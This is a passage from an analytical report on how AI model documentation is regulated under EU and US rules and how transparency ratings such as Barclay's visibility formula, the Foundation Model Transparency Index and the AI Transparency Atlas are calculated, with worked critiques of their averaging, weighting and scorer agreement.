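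The cards also had no common structure. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight. A person reading a single card can cope with an unusual heading, so this harms the hospital's clinicians less than it might seem. But it makes comparing hundreds of cards much harder, whether a person or a program does it.

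The largest developers publish much more, but they emphasise different things. Mamirov and colleagues compared documents for five leading models of late 2025. OpenAI's documents for GPT-5 had the most extensive sections on safety testing, including attempts by outside organisations to make the model misbehave. Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 covered the risks of models that act on their own, as well as the model's welfare. Meta's for Llama 4 emphasised its environmental footprint, among other things, while xAI's for Grok 4.1 concentrated on what the model refuses to do and how well it resists attack. A firm choosing a model for medical summaries would want to know how often each one makes things up. This was one of the topics with the largest gaps when Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models automatically.

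One proposal is for developers of all high-impact models to report the same 20 to 30 essential facts in a format that software can read. This would make comparison easier and still allow tailored documents alongside the shared facts.

### What does EU law require suppliers to pass on?

The AI Act deals separately with what the developer owes the firm and what the firm owes the hospital. Article 53 requires anyone who supplies a general-purpose model, here the developer, to give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties.

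Annex XII lists the minimum contents of the documentation, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable use rules, licence, size and architecture, and the type and origin of its training data. It does not list test results. The general duty to explain a model's limits arguably covers them, but the firm could receive every item in Annex XII without learning how often the model's output contains made-up facts.

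The developer must also keep a fuller file, set out in Annex XI, which regulators can request. It covers how the developer obtained and selected the training data, how it looked for bias, and how much computing power and energy it used. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply, combines this list with the one for downstream providers in a single Model Documentation Form. The form shows whether each item is meant for the Commission's AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers or some combination of them. Developers who sign the code also promise to answer downstream providers' requests for further information within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional.

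These rules leave two important gaps. First, developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare either file unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. If the firm had built its tool on an ordinary open model, it could rely only on what the developer chose to publish and the public summary of training data that the Act still requires. The second gap concerns the two hospitals' records. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts a model normally takes on a model developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and fine-tuning on those records would use far less.

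Article 13 applies only if the tool is "high-risk". The firm would then have to give the hospital instructions for use that state the tool's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may cause harm and the human oversight it needs. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover its performance for particular groups of patients and its training data. This is close to what the buyer and the clinicians in the example need. Whether the tool is high-risk depends largely on whether it counts as a medical device that an outside body has to approve, and software that only writes up notes may not count as one.

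Article 25 connects the two sets of duties. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing what information the suppliers will hand over. CERRE adds that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act. The hospital's role could change, for instance. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer becomes the provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. If the hospital began using the system's summaries to decide which emergency patients to see first, it would take on the firm's duties and need much more information than it had as a customer.

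Only some of these duties apply today. Article 53 has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to bring older ones into compliance. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Articles 13 and 25. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws.

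In December 2026, the developer has to inform the firm, but none of these articles yet requires the firm to pass anything on to the hospital. Medical device and data protection law may require it to share some information, and the hospital has to negotiate for the rest.

### What do US rules require?

The United States is removing the rule that came closest to meeting the hospital's needs. In 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted transparency requirements for AI in certified health software, which it called the first of their kind (HHS, 2023). From January 2025, developers of certified patient-record software had to show users 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool the software included, such as an alert for sepsis. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these attributes covered who built and paid for the tool, what data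 it learned from, how well it performed, and its known risks and limits. Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools.

A new rule, HTI-5, removes both requirements from 28 December 2026. In January, Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) reported that ONC, the department's health technology office, had proposed scrapping 34 of the 60 criteria for certifying health software. Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026) reports that the final version scraps only 14, but it still removes the source attributes.

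ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened this information while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and for anti-discrimination rules. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the department expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, so the figure doesn't show the cost of the source attributes.

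A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some objected that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor such tools, not clinicians at the bedside. ONC may well be right about clinicians, but that does not answer this objection. A safety committee might consult a document only twice a year and still depend on it. However, Nonalgorithmic gives no figures for how often committees consulted the documentation, so it is hard to judge how much hospitals will lose.

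The old rule might not have helped the hospital in the example anyway. It applied only to predictive tools supplied as part of certified software, and ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) describes the certification programme as voluntary. The rule might therefore not have covered a small firm selling a summarising tool directly to hospitals. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals now write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again whenever the model changes. A small rural hospital may lack the bargaining power that a large hospital group could use to insist on this.

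In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for the US government, issued memorandum M-26-04 on buying language models. It told federal agencies to ask suppliers for an acceptable-use policy, for model, system or data cards, for guidance for users and for a way to report problems. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures. The policy would cover a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs but not a private one. The memorandum is meant to check that models are truthful and politically neutral, so a supplier could satisfy it without showing that its medical summaries are accurate.

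### What if the documents are private?

Much of the information these rules require will never be published. The developer can send the Annex XII file to the firm in confidence, and gives regulators the fuller file on request. The Code of Practice encourages developers to consider publishing some of this material but doesn't require them to publish it. The hospital, which uses the tool but builds nothing on the model, has no right under Article 53 to see either file.

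Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes this as a general trend, with voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favouring disclosure "behind closed doors". The nonprofit reviewed more than 150 public papers, articles, websites and reports to see how 13 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, document the effects of their models after release. It looked at four practices: sharing information about usage, supporting research on social effects, reporting incidents and sharing user feedback. According to Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the reviewers divided these into 19 activities.

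The report found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but not how often harms and serious incidents occur. A few leading organisations had made progress, but the others often lagged. The grades are approximate, since one table on the report's web page rates the other organisations' progress on sharing usage information as "limited" and another rates it as "moderate".

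Private records can contain evidence of problems with AI suppliers. Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the first three months the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of its six AI suppliers, over problems that included late decisions and apparently mistaken refusals. The agency did not announce this, and the public found out because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit. Until then, a hospital that researched these suppliers online would probably have found no sign of the demands.

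Developers can have good reasons for secrecy. Several developers in IBM's 2019 study worried about revealing proprietary details, and a full account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. But confidentiality complicates any rating that relies on public pages. Mamirov and colleagues defend using public sources because, they argue, regulators, auditors and downstream users have access to the same information in practice. That is largely true of the hospital before it signs a contract, but less true of the firm, which can ask for the Annex XII file, or of a regulator with the power to demand more.

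Suppose two developers prepare equally thorough files but only one publishes its file. A rating based on public pages would give them very different scores. The hospital could reasonably accept that result, since it can't read the unpublished file, but the scores would mislead the firm, which can read both. If developers move more of their disclosure into private channels, public scores could fall even as regulators learn more about the models.

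## How was the original transparency rating calculated?

Barclay and colleagues adapted their rating from manufacturing, where companies often know little about their suppliers' suppliers. *Unlocking Supply Chain Economic Value Through Multi-Tier Supplier Network Visibility* (Cermeño and Rodas, 2026) reports that most companies still have information only about their direct suppliers, although disruptions increasingly begin much further upstream.

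Researchers at the Politecnico di Milano devised a measure of this "visibility", meaning how much useful information a company can get about its suppliers. Caridi, Crippa and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring visibility to improve supply chain performance*, refined it over six months with the supply chain managers of nine leading companies. They wanted companies to use it to compare themselves with others and find where they most urgently needed better information. They presented only limited evidence from practice.

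### Twelve judgements for each supplier

*The benefits of supply chain visibility* (Caridi, Moretto and colleagues, 2014) sets out the full calculation. A company's own staff judge four types of information about each supplier: events, such as a notice that goods are on their way; current status, such as stock levels; master data, which describes the features of products and components; and plans, such as production schedules. They give each type three scores from 1 to 4, for the quantity of information the company receives, its accuracy and its freshness, which makes twelve scores per supplier.

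The staff combine the scores using geometric means. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, and the geometric mean of four numbers is the fourth root of their product. A low score pulls down a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. For example, the ordinary average of 1 and 4 is 2.5, but their geometric mean is 2. The staff take the geometric mean of the four quantity scores, and do the same for the four accuracy scores and the four freshness scores. The geometric mean of the accuracy and freshness figures is the quality of the information, and the geometric mean of quantity and quality is the supplier's visibility.

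The company's overall score is a weighted sum of these results. A supplier's weight depends on the value of what it sells into the chain, how critical its goods are (their effect on profit and the risk of losing the supply) and how close it is to the company. Direct suppliers get full weight for closeness. A more distant supplier's closeness weight falls by the share of the final price that the firms in between added. For example, if a direct supplier charges €100 for a part and added €60 of that value itself, its own supplier has a closeness weight of 0.4.

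Because of the closeness weight, knowing almost nothing about a distant supplier lowers a company's score less than knowing as little about a direct one, so the weight does not penalise distance.

Caridi and colleagues tried the measure at an aerospace company with about 400 direct suppliers. The company's buyers answered questionnaires about its major suppliers, and it scored 2.15 on the scale from 1 to 4. Its managers then estimated what perfect visibility would be worth. For example, the company held €100 million more in raw materials than its target, and they thought perfect visibility could cut that excess by €29 million. These were forecasts rather than measured savings, but they connected the score to something the company wanted.

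### Three judgements for each contributor

In the 2019 adaptation, the user or auditor of an AI model takes the place of the manufacturing company, and the contributing nodes take the place of its suppliers. Barclay and colleagues kept only the master data category, which reduces the twelve judgements to three. The assessor reads whatever documentation comes with the model and scores every node on this scale:

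| Score | Quantity | Freshness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very little, or too little to be useful | No updates at all | Can be shown to be wrong |
| 2 | Has gaps | Out of date | Probably wrong |
| 3 | Enough to gain confidence | Updated when something changes | Probably right |
| 4 | Enough for the reader to check it | Checked in real time | Backed by evidence that others can check |

The difference between a 3 and a 4 matters most to an auditor, because assurance requires information that the reader can check. A 4 means the reader can check it, while a 3 means only that the reader has good reason to believe it.

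The calculation has three steps:

Quality of a node's information = √(accuracy × freshness)

Visibility of a node = √(quantity × quality)

Rating of the model = the sum of the node visibilities ÷ the number of nodes

Suppose a dataset scores 3 for quantity, 2 for freshness and 3 for accuracy. Its quality is √(3 × 2) = 2.45, and its visibility is √(3 × 2.45) = 2.71. The rating of a whole model lies between 1 and 4, so a model with no documentation would get 1 rather than 0.

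Quantity influences the result as much as accuracy and freshness together, so plentiful documentation can make up for inaccuracy. For example, two datasets might both score 3 for freshness because their developers update the records whenever something changes. The first has ample documentation that is demonstrably wrong, so it scores 4 for quantity and 1 for accuracy. The second has gaps in its documentation, but everything in it is verifiable, so it scores 2 for quantity and 4 for accuracy. Both get a visibility of 2.63, though an auditor would surely prefer the second.

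In their 2020 follow-up paper, Barclay and colleagues present it as an advantage that the method does not penalise stale or unvalidated information too heavily if there is enough relevant documentation overall. That is reasonable for an old but thorough research paper, but less so for documents known to be false.

### The four scenarios

Barclay and colleagues tried the formula on a simple production process. One person labels the raw data, and an engineer uses the labelled data to train a model. The three nodes are the data source, the labeller and the engineer. The labelled dataset is not a node, because its score would only repeat those of the source and the labeller.

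The first model is new, and the organisation that built it also uses it. The users can ask the people involved about anything, so every judgement is a 4 and the model's rating is 4.00.

A few years later, the same model is still in use but its builders have moved on. The two people now score 3 on everything. The data source also scores 3 for quantity and accuracy but only 2 for freshness, which gives the 2.71 calculated above. The rating is (2.71 + 3 + 3) / 3 = 2.90.

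Most of this fall comes from no longer being able to check things, not from the age of the records. If every judgement had dropped from 4 to 3, the rating would have been 3.00, and the out-of-date information about the data source removes only another 0.10. Even the scores for quantity fall, although nobody has deleted a document, so the original 4.00 depended on access to colleagues as well as on documents.

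Rules can also change while a model is in use. *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models* (Barclay, Preece and colleagues, 2021) cites a South African case reported by the US development agency USAID. A privacy law introduced in 2013 created doubt about whether AI systems already in use had the necessary arrangements for sharing and managing data. Essential services were suspended, including the distribution of medicine for chronic illnesses. A record that gave readers enough confidence before such a law might not do so afterwards, even if it was still accurate, so an assessor would have to score it again.

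The other two models come from third parties. One has such sparse documentation that a buyer can learn almost nothing about any of the contributors. Each node scores 1.19, so the rating is also 1.19. That score corresponds to a 1 for quantity and a 1 and a 2 for the other two criteria.

The last model is a professional product with full supporting information and perhaps an email address for questions. Each node scores 4 for quantity and 3 for freshness and accuracy, which gives √(4 × 3) = 3.46. The supplier could raise this score by proving its staff's qualifications, but Barclay and colleagues note that it would also have to protect the staff's privacy and its own commercial secrets.

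The well-documented model from strangers scores 3.46, while the ageing in-house model scores 2.90. At least with these invented scores, good documentation can outweigh the distance between organisations.

The comparison also assumes that the supplier keeps its records up to date. If the records became out of date, giving every node a freshness of 2, the purchased model would score 3.13 and still be ahead. If the supplier had never updated them, the model would score 2.63 and fall behind. A buyer who expects to use a model for years should therefore ask who will maintain its documentation.

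### What happened to distance?

Caridi and colleagues weighted each supplier separately, but Barclay and colleagues gave all nodes the same weight. This removed the term for closeness, so the formula no longer includes the distance between developer and deployer. That distance affects the rating only if it leads the assessor to give lower scores for quantity, freshness or accuracy.

Dropping the closeness weight was probably better than keeping it, because it would have made a remote dataset count for less, and the origin of the training data is one of the main things an auditor wants to know. A manufacturer may have little money at stake in a distant supplier, but a biased dataset can affect a model's behaviour however many organisations handled the model afterwards.

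Leaving distance out of the formula also makes some sense. If a deployer five steps from the developer has complete and verifiable records, the distance has not reduced transparency. The rating measures what distance is supposed to damage rather than distance itself, so it cannot show whether poor documentation is due to distance or to a developer who never wrote anything down.

Distance also affects the rating because the result depends on who gives it. People who work with the builders of the new in-house model rate it 4.00, but a customer who received only the files might rate it much lower. This is not a problem in manufacturing, where a company calculates the score for its own use. In a public marketplace, someone has to decide whose view the published number represents. For a buyer, the sensible choice would be the view of a stranger who has only what the developer supplies to customers.

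### How can an average hide a gap?

Suppose a model's two human contributors are fully documented and score 4 each, but its training data is almost undocumented and scores 1.19. Its rating is (1.19 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 3.06, which is higher than the 2.90 of the ageing in-house model, whose data source scores 2.71. If the retailer had bought this model to sort its reviews, it could tell the auditor who trained the model but almost nothing about the data.

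If ten people shared the labelling, all of them fully documented, there would be twelve nodes instead of three, and the rating would rise to (1.19 + 11 × 4) / 12 = 3.77. Nobody would know any more about the training data. With enough well-documented labellers, the developer could bring the rating as close to 4 as it liked.

One alternative is to give the model the score of its worst node. The table compares this rule with the average.

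| Model | Average of nodes | Lowest node |
|---|---|---|
| New, in-house | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| The same model some years later | 2.90 | 2.71 |
| Third-party, sparsely documented | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Third-party, well documented | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| Almost undocumented data, two fully documented people | 3.06 | 1.19 |
| The same, with the labelling shared among ten people | 3.77 | 1.19 |

The lowest-node rule puts the original four models in the same order as the average does, and it exposes the missing information in the other two. Its serious drawback is that a developer who cannot trace one old dataset would gain nothing by documenting everything else, even though the deployer would benefit from that documentation. Developers would also have more reason to leave a bad node off the list, because that node alone would determine the whole rating.

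Averaging doesn't remove that temptation. If the developer in the example had used two datasets, one well documented and one not, it could raise its average by leaving out the second. Either rule works only if the list of contributors is complete. An assessor knows that a model must have some training data, but can't easily tell whether a further source is missing.

A geometric mean across the nodes would be a compromise, and the method already combines scores within a node this way. The model with almost undocumented data would then score 2.67, below the ageing in-house model. But sharing the labelling among ten people would still raise that score to 3.62.

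Fixed weights for each role would prevent the dilution. If the data counted for half of the rating, the labelling for a quarter and the training for a quarter, the model would score 2.59 whether one person labelled the data or ten people did. But somebody would have to justify those weights, and the right ones probably depend on the model and on what the reader wants to know. The simplest remedy may be to publish the lowest score alongside the average and name the node with the lowest score.

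The problem occurs in both of the real models that Barclay and colleagues scored in 2020. For GoogleNet, the image classifier, the original pictures came from search engine results, and nobody could trace each one to its source. This node scored 1.31. The researchers who curated the pictures into the ImageNet dataset scored 3.22, and the maintainers of ModelHub, the site offering the model, scored 3.13. The average is just over 2.5. Barclay and colleagues accurately observe that the better documentation elsewhere brings the overall rating up to a "reasonable level", but that rating would not help anyone asking about the pictures.

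DistilBERT, the language model, received 3.12. Its lowest-rated node was English Wikipedia, at 2.28, because no document explained exactly how the developers had obtained the text.

### Who counts as a contributor?

Before scoring anything, the assessor has to decide what counts as a node, and the method has no firm rule for this. In the 2020 paper, a whole research team counts as one node, while in the simple scenarios each node is one person. This choice can change the rating a great deal, as the example with ten labellers shows.

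The effect can also go the other way. A model might have a fully documented dataset and engineer, with the data labelled by a thousand anonymous online workers who each score 1.19. The model scores 3.06 if the workers count as one node, but about 1.2 if each counts separately. Barclay and colleagues mention crowd workers among their caveats, but the formula does not specify how to count them.

GoogleNet raises a different difficulty because ModelHub's maintainers took the model from another project, the Open Neural Network Exchange, which hosted a trained replication of a design that other researchers had published. The assessment has no separate node for whoever trained that replication, so several hand-overs appear as a single contributor. That contributor scored 4 for quantity, helped by good documentation of the original design. Barclay and colleagues argue that the original documentation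 remains valid if the conversion was reliable or if users can compare the two versions. But an auditor who wanted to know who trained this particular copy would still need a name other than the listed contributor's.

The same thing can happen when a developer fine-tunes an existing model. Barclay and colleagues say an assessor should first review the existing model separately, then treat its training data as part of the engineer's contribution to the new one. For a small firm that adapts a large language model, this could put nearly all the training data into one of three nodes. The separate review would contain the missing detail, but a buyer given only the final number would not see it.

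### How much depends on the assessor?

Barclay and colleagues call the scores subjective and say that the assessor must understand the type of AI involved. A retailer without that expertise could not easily produce its own rating and would have to rely on someone else's.

Barclay and colleagues' own papers show, on a small scale, how judgements vary. The 2020 paper uses the same formula and scale as the 2019 one but gives two of the four scenarios different ratings. The new in-house model drops from 4.00 to 3.67 because its data source now scores 3 on every criterion, on the grounds that the data might have come from outside the organisation. The sparsely documented model rises from 1.19 to 1.31, with a 3 for accuracy even though there is hardly any information to assess. The other two ratings and the order of the four models stay the same.

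These models are invented, so the revisions may only reflect second thoughts about the examples. Assessors could also disagree about real documents. DistilBERT's Wikipedia text scored 3 for quantity, meaning enough information to gain confidence, although nobody had recorded how the developers obtained the text. Another assessor could reasonably give it a 2, which would lower the node from 2.28 to 1.86 and the whole model's rating by about 0.1. One such disagreement has little effect, but several in the same direction could change which of two similar models got the higher rating. Barclay and colleagues did not ask independent assessors to score the same model, so the typical difference between assessors is unknown.

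Freshness looked like the easiest of the judgements that Barclay and colleagues hoped to automate, because researchers could already detect abandoned software projects and similar methods might identify datasets that nobody maintains. *Operationalising artificial intelligence bills of materials for verifiable AI provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a bill of materials with automated and cryptographic checks, which could supply some of the necessary data. Software could confirm that a record exists and that nobody has altered it, but deciding whether the record contains enough information to "gain confidence" is much harder to automate.

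Barclay and colleagues proposed the equal weights as a starting point, too, and left later research to test how other weights would affect the results. The 2020 paper repeats this plan but does not carry it out.

Their 2021 paper on digital credentials, which are signed statements that software can verify, did not change the method either. It describes the rating briefly, replacing "quantity" with "completeness", and again calls it subjective. Barclay and colleagues still considered the rating useful for comparing models and for guiding improvements to documentation, and they proposed testing its value with practitioners. Barclay's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Providing Verifiable Oversight for Scrutability, Assurance and Accountability in Data-driven Systems*, does not list a transparency rating among its main results, which are a framework for identifying contributors, a bill of materials and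 software designs for verifying claims.

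## How do today's ratings work, and do they agree?

Barclay and colleagues hoped that a number anyone could compare would one day replace their subjective scores. Today's ratings come closer to this because assessors answer many narrow questions instead of making a few broad judgements. For example, an assessor checks whether the developer has published a dataset's size, rather than deciding whether there is "enough" information about the dataset. Two people using the same rating can agree on that fairly easily, but teams that design separate ratings may still choose different questions.

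### One hundred points per company

The best-known rating is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched in 2023. A foundation model is a large model that other organisations can adapt to many uses. The Index rates companies that develop these models, using one flagship model from each. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third and latest edition, published in December.

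The rating has 100 indicators, each worth one point, in three domains that follow the supply chain. The 34 upstream indicators cover what went into the model, such as its five largest sources of licensed data, the pay of people who wrote training examples and the energy used in training. Another 30 cover the model itself and its release, including its design, its risks and its terms of use. The 36 downstream indicators cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. Each indicator comes with an example of an acceptable answer and notes on what earns the point.

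The team asked 23 companies to submit a report answering the questions, and seven agreed. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the team compiled the reports from public documents, with an AI agent searching in parallel. Two researchers then independently scored every indicator, settled their disagreements and sent each company its results. Companies could clarify, correct or add to their answers, which raised scores by 9.71 points on average. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

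The final scores ranged from 14 (xAI and Midjourney) to 95 (IBM), with an average of 40.69. Companies did worst on the upstream questions, where they averaged 9.2 points out of 34. IBM earned all 34, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. The only upstream fact that a clear majority of companies disclosed was who supplied their computing power.

A total can therefore mislead the retailer's auditor, who wants to know where the training data came from. Anthropic scored 46 overall and xAI scored 14, but Anthropic earned only three of its points upstream and xAI earned one. The 2019 formula had the same weakness, since good documentation elsewhere could hide missing documentation of the data. But the Index publishes separate scores for each domain, so the auditor can ignore the total.

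Yes-or-no questions also hide differences in detail. In 2024, AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips, and specified the types. In 2025, it gave only a rough total of 1,500 processors for its new model, about 60% from Nvidia and 40% from Google. Wan and colleagues list this among the answers that became less precise without changing the score.

A rule introduced in 2025 covers information that another company holds. For example, a developer that rents computers from a cloud company may not know how much energy they used. It can now earn the point for energy use by stating that it lacks the figure and naming the company that has it. If a contract forbids disclosure, the developer generally earns the point by saying so. This is fair to the developer, and an auditor can use the name to follow up. But a reader who sees only the point can't tell whether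 the energy figure is public.

### How much do the scorers disagree?

The two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 judgements (100 for each of the 13 companies). They would have agreed on some of these by luck. Suppose that both had awarded points at random, each at the average rate of 40.69%. They would both have awarded the point in 0.4069² = 16.6% of cases and both withheld it in 0.5931² = 35.2%, so they would have agreed about 51.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

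(0.894 − 0.517) ÷ (1 − 0.517) = 0.78

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers did this scoring before the companies replied, when the average score was only about 31. Using that average gives a kappa of 0.75. Either figure is good for work of this kind. The 2019 method has no equivalent figure.

The 138 disagreements still amount to nearly eleven per company. If the two scorers were equally likely to give the higher score in each one, their totals for a company would typically have differed by about three points. Discussion will have removed some of this error, but the gaps between Google's 41 and Amazon's 39, and between DeepSeek's 32 and Meta's 31, are too small to read much into. The gap between IBM and xAI is far too large to be explained by such disagreements.

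Scorers can agree only about the evidence they have, and the search for that evidence can also introduce errors. Wan and colleagues compared the AI agent's search with their own for the six companies that had not written reports. On average, the agent found additional relevant information on 13 indicators per company and missed information that the researchers had found on eight. Two careful searches of the same kinds of source therefore differed on about a fifth of the indicators, though not every difference would change a score. The 89.4% does not reflect these differences.

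The agent did best on downstream questions, where the evidence consists of small facts scattered over many pages. The researchers did better on upstream ones, which usually require close reading of a few long documents. The agent also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, and spotting it often took an expert.

### Did companies become more secretive in 2025?

The Index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports the fall and notes that the criteria had changed, but people who read only the title will miss that. Almost everything about the Index changed between editions.

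| Edition | Companies | Questions | Who compiled the evidence | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The original 100 | The Index team | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The same 100 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 55 new, 36 altered, 9 unchanged | Seven companies; the team for the other six | 40.69 | 95 |

The first comparison is easier to interpret than the second because *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same indicators as the year before, so stricter questions cannot explain any of that change. However, companies submitted their own reports for the first time, which made public new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. Much of the rise therefore reflects genuine disclosure requested for the Index.

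In 2025 the questions became harder. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation". Now it must list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. To earn the point for making a test reproducible, it must publish the code and prompts. A company that published the same information in both years could easily have lost points.

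The 2025 edition also left out five of the 14 companies rated in 2024 and added four (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), which averaged 21.5. The nine companies in both editions fell by an average of only 5 or 6 points, calculated from the individual changes in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) and in the paper by Wan and colleagues. About two thirds of the 17-point drop in the average score therefore comes from rating different companies.

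That smaller fall is an average of very different results. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16. The other seven companies all fell, but Mistral's 37-point drop accounts for most of the average fall, which would be about two points or less without it. Mistral had also stopped writing its own report, which probably contributed to its drop, since companies that wrote one in 2025 averaged 54 and the others averaged 25. But secretive companies are presumably less willing to write a report, so the 29-point gap may not all come from writing one.

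Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text) but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its supplier of computing power. Meta still named the type of chip it used but no longer said how many. According to Stanford CRFM, the share of invited companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

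Wan and colleagues give examples of companies disclosing less, which justifies their report that some companies became less open. But the fall from 58 to 41 does not measure how much less open they became. The nine unchanged indicators could test this directly, because scoring the nine returning companies on them would give 81 comparisons in which both the question and the company stay the same. Wan and colleagues give no total for these comparisons.

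### A score for six cents

The Index took its team a year. Mamirov and colleagues, whose survey showed how little model cards have in common, built the AI Transparency Atlas to rate documentation automatically, using only public sources. It scored 50 models for less than $3 in total.

For each topic, such as a model's resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get it to break its safety rules), the program writes search queries and collects passages from model cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models independently read the passages and label the information as detailed, only mentioned or absent. The majority label determines how much of the topic's weight the rated model receives, and the points add up to a score out of 100.

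Mamirov and colleagues chose weights that favour safety. Safety evaluation counts for 25% of the score, and critical risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, count for another 20%. Training data and its processing count for 15% and energy use for 1%. A developer that disclosed nothing about its training data could still score 85%.

The largest losses were on deception, where the 50 models together lost 148 of the 200 available points (four per model), or 74%. They lost 62% of the available points on hallucinations (made-up facts) and 58% on tests of child safety.

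The description of the method has some gaps. The text refers to eight sections and 23 subsections, but the table of weights lists 36 subsections. The weights add up to 100 only if all 36 count, so the table is probably right and the 23 may be left over from an earlier version. If the program scored only 23, a reader couldn't tell which ones or with what weights. Mamirov and colleagues also don't explain what happens when the three models choose three different labels, or what fraction of the points a topic gets if the documents only mention it.

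More importantly, they report no comparison with human scorers. Agreement among three language models is weaker evidence than agreement among three people with different training, because the models may make the same mistakes. All three also read the same search results, so a failed search misleads all of them. The Index team's experience with its own agent suggests that the models will occasionally accept a plausible but irrelevant passage. Comparing their scores with human scores for even two or three models would show how often this happens.

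The Atlas takes its regulatory baseline from Annex IV of the EU's AI Act, which is an odd choice for general-purpose models. Annex IV lists the technical documentation for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. It covers a system's intended purpose, arrangements for human oversight and a plan for monitoring the system in use. A company that sells such software can supply these details, but the developer of a general language model can't know every purpose its customers will use it for. Annexes XI and XII, which the Act applies to general-purpose models, would have been the natural starting point.

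The mismatch matters less in practice because the Atlas borrows only loosely from the law. Its table omits human oversight and later monitoring, and many of its topics come from the developers' own documents. The scores are still a reasonable guide to whether a developer writes publicly about safety. But the "80% compliance" that Mamirov and colleagues report for leading developers is compliance with the Atlas, not with the law.

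In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) assessed 39 language models for German public authorities on how well they perform office tasks and how openly their developers document them. The team works for the Bundesdruckerei, the state-owned company that prints Germany's passports. The 21 transparency questions come from the Model Documentation Form in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (*From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations*, 2026). The team published its reasons and sources for all 819 answers and had an automated agent score everything separately as a check.

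Some companies that sell software for managing AI also rate models. Trustible, for example, introduced transparency ratings for language models in 2024. Such ratings can suit a buyer's particular needs, but these companies have a commercial interest in persuading organisations that model documentation needs outside assessment.

### Grades for a single document

A much narrower rating, from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, covers the public summaries of training data that the AI Act requires. These summaries follow an official template, which Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) turned into 242 questions in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. Each answer scores 0, 0.5 or 1.

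In AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, each question has a weight from 1 to 25, based on how important the assessors consider it. The question about the date of the last update has a weight of 1, while four questions about the list of websites from which the developer collected text each have a weight of 25. A summary receives two grades from A+ to F, one for transparency (whether the information is there and clear) and one for usefulness (whether people such as authors and artists could act on it).

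The AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them by early December 2026, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. The top grades mostly go to small or publicly funded developers, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) explains the low grades. Most developers say they used Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, but not which version, so nobody can look up the pages. No developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. The Lab also objected to wording such as "may use", which leaves readers unsure whether the developer did what it describes.

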